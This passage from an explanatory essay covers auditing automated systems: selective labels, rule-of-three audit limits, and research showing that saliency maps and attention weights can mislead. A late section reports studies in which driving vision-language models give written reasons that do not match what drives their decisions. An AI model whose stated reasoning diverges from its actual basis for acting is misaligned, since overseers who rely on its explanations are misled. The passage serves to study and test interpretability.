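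Sometimes a robot encounters something new and nobody is available to ask about it. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a robot whose designer chose its objective in a simulated landscape without lava, and which then enters a landscape that has some. The method assumes only that the objective worked well in the original landscape, so the value of lava is unknown. The software therefore considers many possible values and plans a route that avoids the risk. One way to do this, according to *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), is to choose the plan with the highest worst-case reward.

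This kind of caution can backfire in a ranking system. If the rover used the lower of each rock's two scores, E would come fourth, ahead of only D. That is sensible if the main aim is to avoid wasted measurements, but on a mission looking for surprises, the rover would be ranking unfamiliar rocks low *because* they were unfamiliar. When it is unclear how much an object matters, a car should probably use the higher score, because a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

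### What operators never see

As the first section explained, operators notice false alarms among the 50 recordings a system sends, but not misses among the 950 it doesn't. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*. In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) gives the examples of a bank, which finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it grants one, and an employer, which finds out how well someone works only after hiring them.

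The system doesn't select cases at random, so results from the selected cases alone are a biased guide to the rest. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that statisticians can correct for this under two assumptions. Among cases with the same recorded features, selection must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of selection. A system that always sends its top 50 recordings breaks the second assumption, because low-ranked recordings have no chance of selection unless there is also a random audit.

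Suppose 40 of the 50 recordings sent are important, which is a precision of 80%. The operators then inspect a random 100 of the 950 unsent recordings and find nothing important. If a share p of the unsent recordings is important, the chance of this result is about

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰,

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03. At 95% confidence, the audit therefore rules out only rates above about 3%, and 3% of 950 is some 28 missed recordings. The system might have sent 40 of 68 important recordings, a recall of just 59%.

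*Missing data as data* gives the shortcut for this calculation, the *rule of three*. If a random sample of n cases contains none of what people are looking for, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. Operators who want more certainty have to accept a higher limit, which at 99% confidence is about 4.5%, or 43 misses.

The rule slightly overstates the limit when the audit covers much of the pile. The last column of the table corrects for this.

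| Recordings inspected, none important | Upper limit by the rule of three | Most misses still plausible among the 950 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 26 |
| 300 | 1% | 7 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 2 |

The operators would have to inspect 903 of the 950 recordings to rule out a single miss at this confidence. Audits are therefore much better at finding a systematic fault than a rare one. If the system had missed three recordings, an audit of 100 would have a 72% chance of finding none of them.

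A *stratified* audit inspects more of the observations where the operators suspect a problem. Suppose 50 of the unsent recordings come from crowded water samples, which the software handles badly. A simple random audit of 100 would include only about five of them, and if all five were unimportant, up to 21 of the 50 could still be misses. If the operators instead inspect 40 of the crowded recordings and 60 of the others, and find no important ones, at most one miss is plausible among the crowded recordings, but the limit for the other 900 rises from 26 misses to 42. The rule of three also applies within each group, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for side effects in different groups of patients.

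All these limits assume that the inspectors recognise what matters. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the inspectors recognise only half of the important recordings, a clean audit of 100 is compatible with about 56 misses instead of 28. The geologists who failed to identify the petrified wood near Flagstaff could also have missed it in an audit. Even careful inspectors may disagree, as annotators of driving scenes did. The audit should also include whatever the filters removed and some raw data in which the detector found nothing.

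### Explanations that look right

Operators might hope to avoid these difficulties by examining how the system makes its choices. For neural networks, engineers often use *saliency maps*, which colour the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the output. If a network ranks a rock first and the map highlights the rock's layers, operators would naturally conclude that the layers caused the ranking.

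Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested such maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. A map that depends on what the network has learned should then change. Maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same. Maps from two other methods still showed the outline of the bird in a test image, although their values had changed greatly. Simple gradients and GradCAM passed. When the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels in another test, some of the maps still looked plausible.

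The maps that failed closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using the network. People expect the outline of an object to matter, so these maps looked convincing. The test has critics, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) cites later work in which Guided Backpropagation passed a revised version with several objects in each image. Passing the test shows that a method's maps depend on the network, but it doesn't show that they are correct.

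In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how others had used saliency maps to explain software that plays video games. Of the 46 claims they found, only three came with further experimental evidence. They then tested some explanations by changing the games. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, a map highlighted a gap in the wall, suggesting that the software had learned to aim for gaps. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the gap was highlighted more strongly in some positions than in others. In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Different changes to the score harmed the software's play to different degrees, but the maps stayed much the same. The researchers concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for confirming them.

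Recent work has found similar problems in driving software. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, examined more than 80,000 simulated scenes with PlanT 2.0, a newer version of the planning network in the HOIST study. They removed each object in turn and calculated

relevance = max(change in planned speed / 2 m/s, average shift in planned path / 1.5 m).

An object counted as relevant if the result was above 1. For example, if removing a slow car raises the planned speed by 5 metres per second, the car's relevance is at least 2.5. The researchers then checked whether the network's attention weights identified the same objects. They tried three ways of combining the weights. None found all the relevant objects, and settings that found more of them also produced more false alarms. Attention worked well on simple single-lane roads but less well on multi-lane roads and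 at intersections.

The thresholds in this formula are high because listing the same objects in a different order sometimes changed the plan. In 1% of cases, reordering them changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second. A pedestrian whose removal changed the speed by 1.9 metres per second would therefore fall below the threshold and count as irrelevant. Removing objects one at a time also overlooks pairs that have the same effect, as explained earlier.

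In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) use breast scans to show that the result of a removal test can also depend on how regions are removed. They removed the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how quickly the network lost confidence, using a score that is lower for better maps. When they painted the regions black, the best map scored 0.346 and a random order scored 0.355, so the maps seemed nearly useless. When they hid the regions inside the network instead, the best maps scored 0.336 and a random order scored 0.512. The black patches probably disrupted the network because it had never seen such images. The study covers one task and a network that was right only 57% of the time, but the same risk applies to any test that edits an image.

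A model's written explanations can also hide a mismatch. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), vision-language models judged scenes from videos of road accidents. They changed their decisions about equally often whether the researchers hid an object that had caused the danger or one that hadn't, whereas people changed theirs only when the cause was hidden. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that replacing the written reasoning of a driving model called AlpaMayo-1.5 didn't measurably change its planned path. The researchers tested this on only one scene, so the result shows that the path doesn't always depend on the written reasoning, but not how often this happens.

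Comparing a trained network with one whose weights are random helps expose meaningless explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found signs of a response. The paper lists several methods of explaining neural networks that can produce equally plausible results when the weights are random. It recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network and trusting only findings that clearly exceed that baseline.

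The most direct remedy is to test a specific claim about the model by changing its input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than guessing at how a model behaves. Running the model many times on suitable inputs can do better. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) applies this idea to written reasons. The researchers remove the object cited in the model's stated reason from the image, run the model again, and check whether the reason and the planned path both change.

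Geologists could test a rover's network in the same way, without editing any images. They would collect pairs of photographs showing rocks of similar brightness, size and distance, with layers in only one rock of each pair. If the network scores both rocks in each pair about the same, it isn't ranking rocks by their layers, even if the map highlights the layers.
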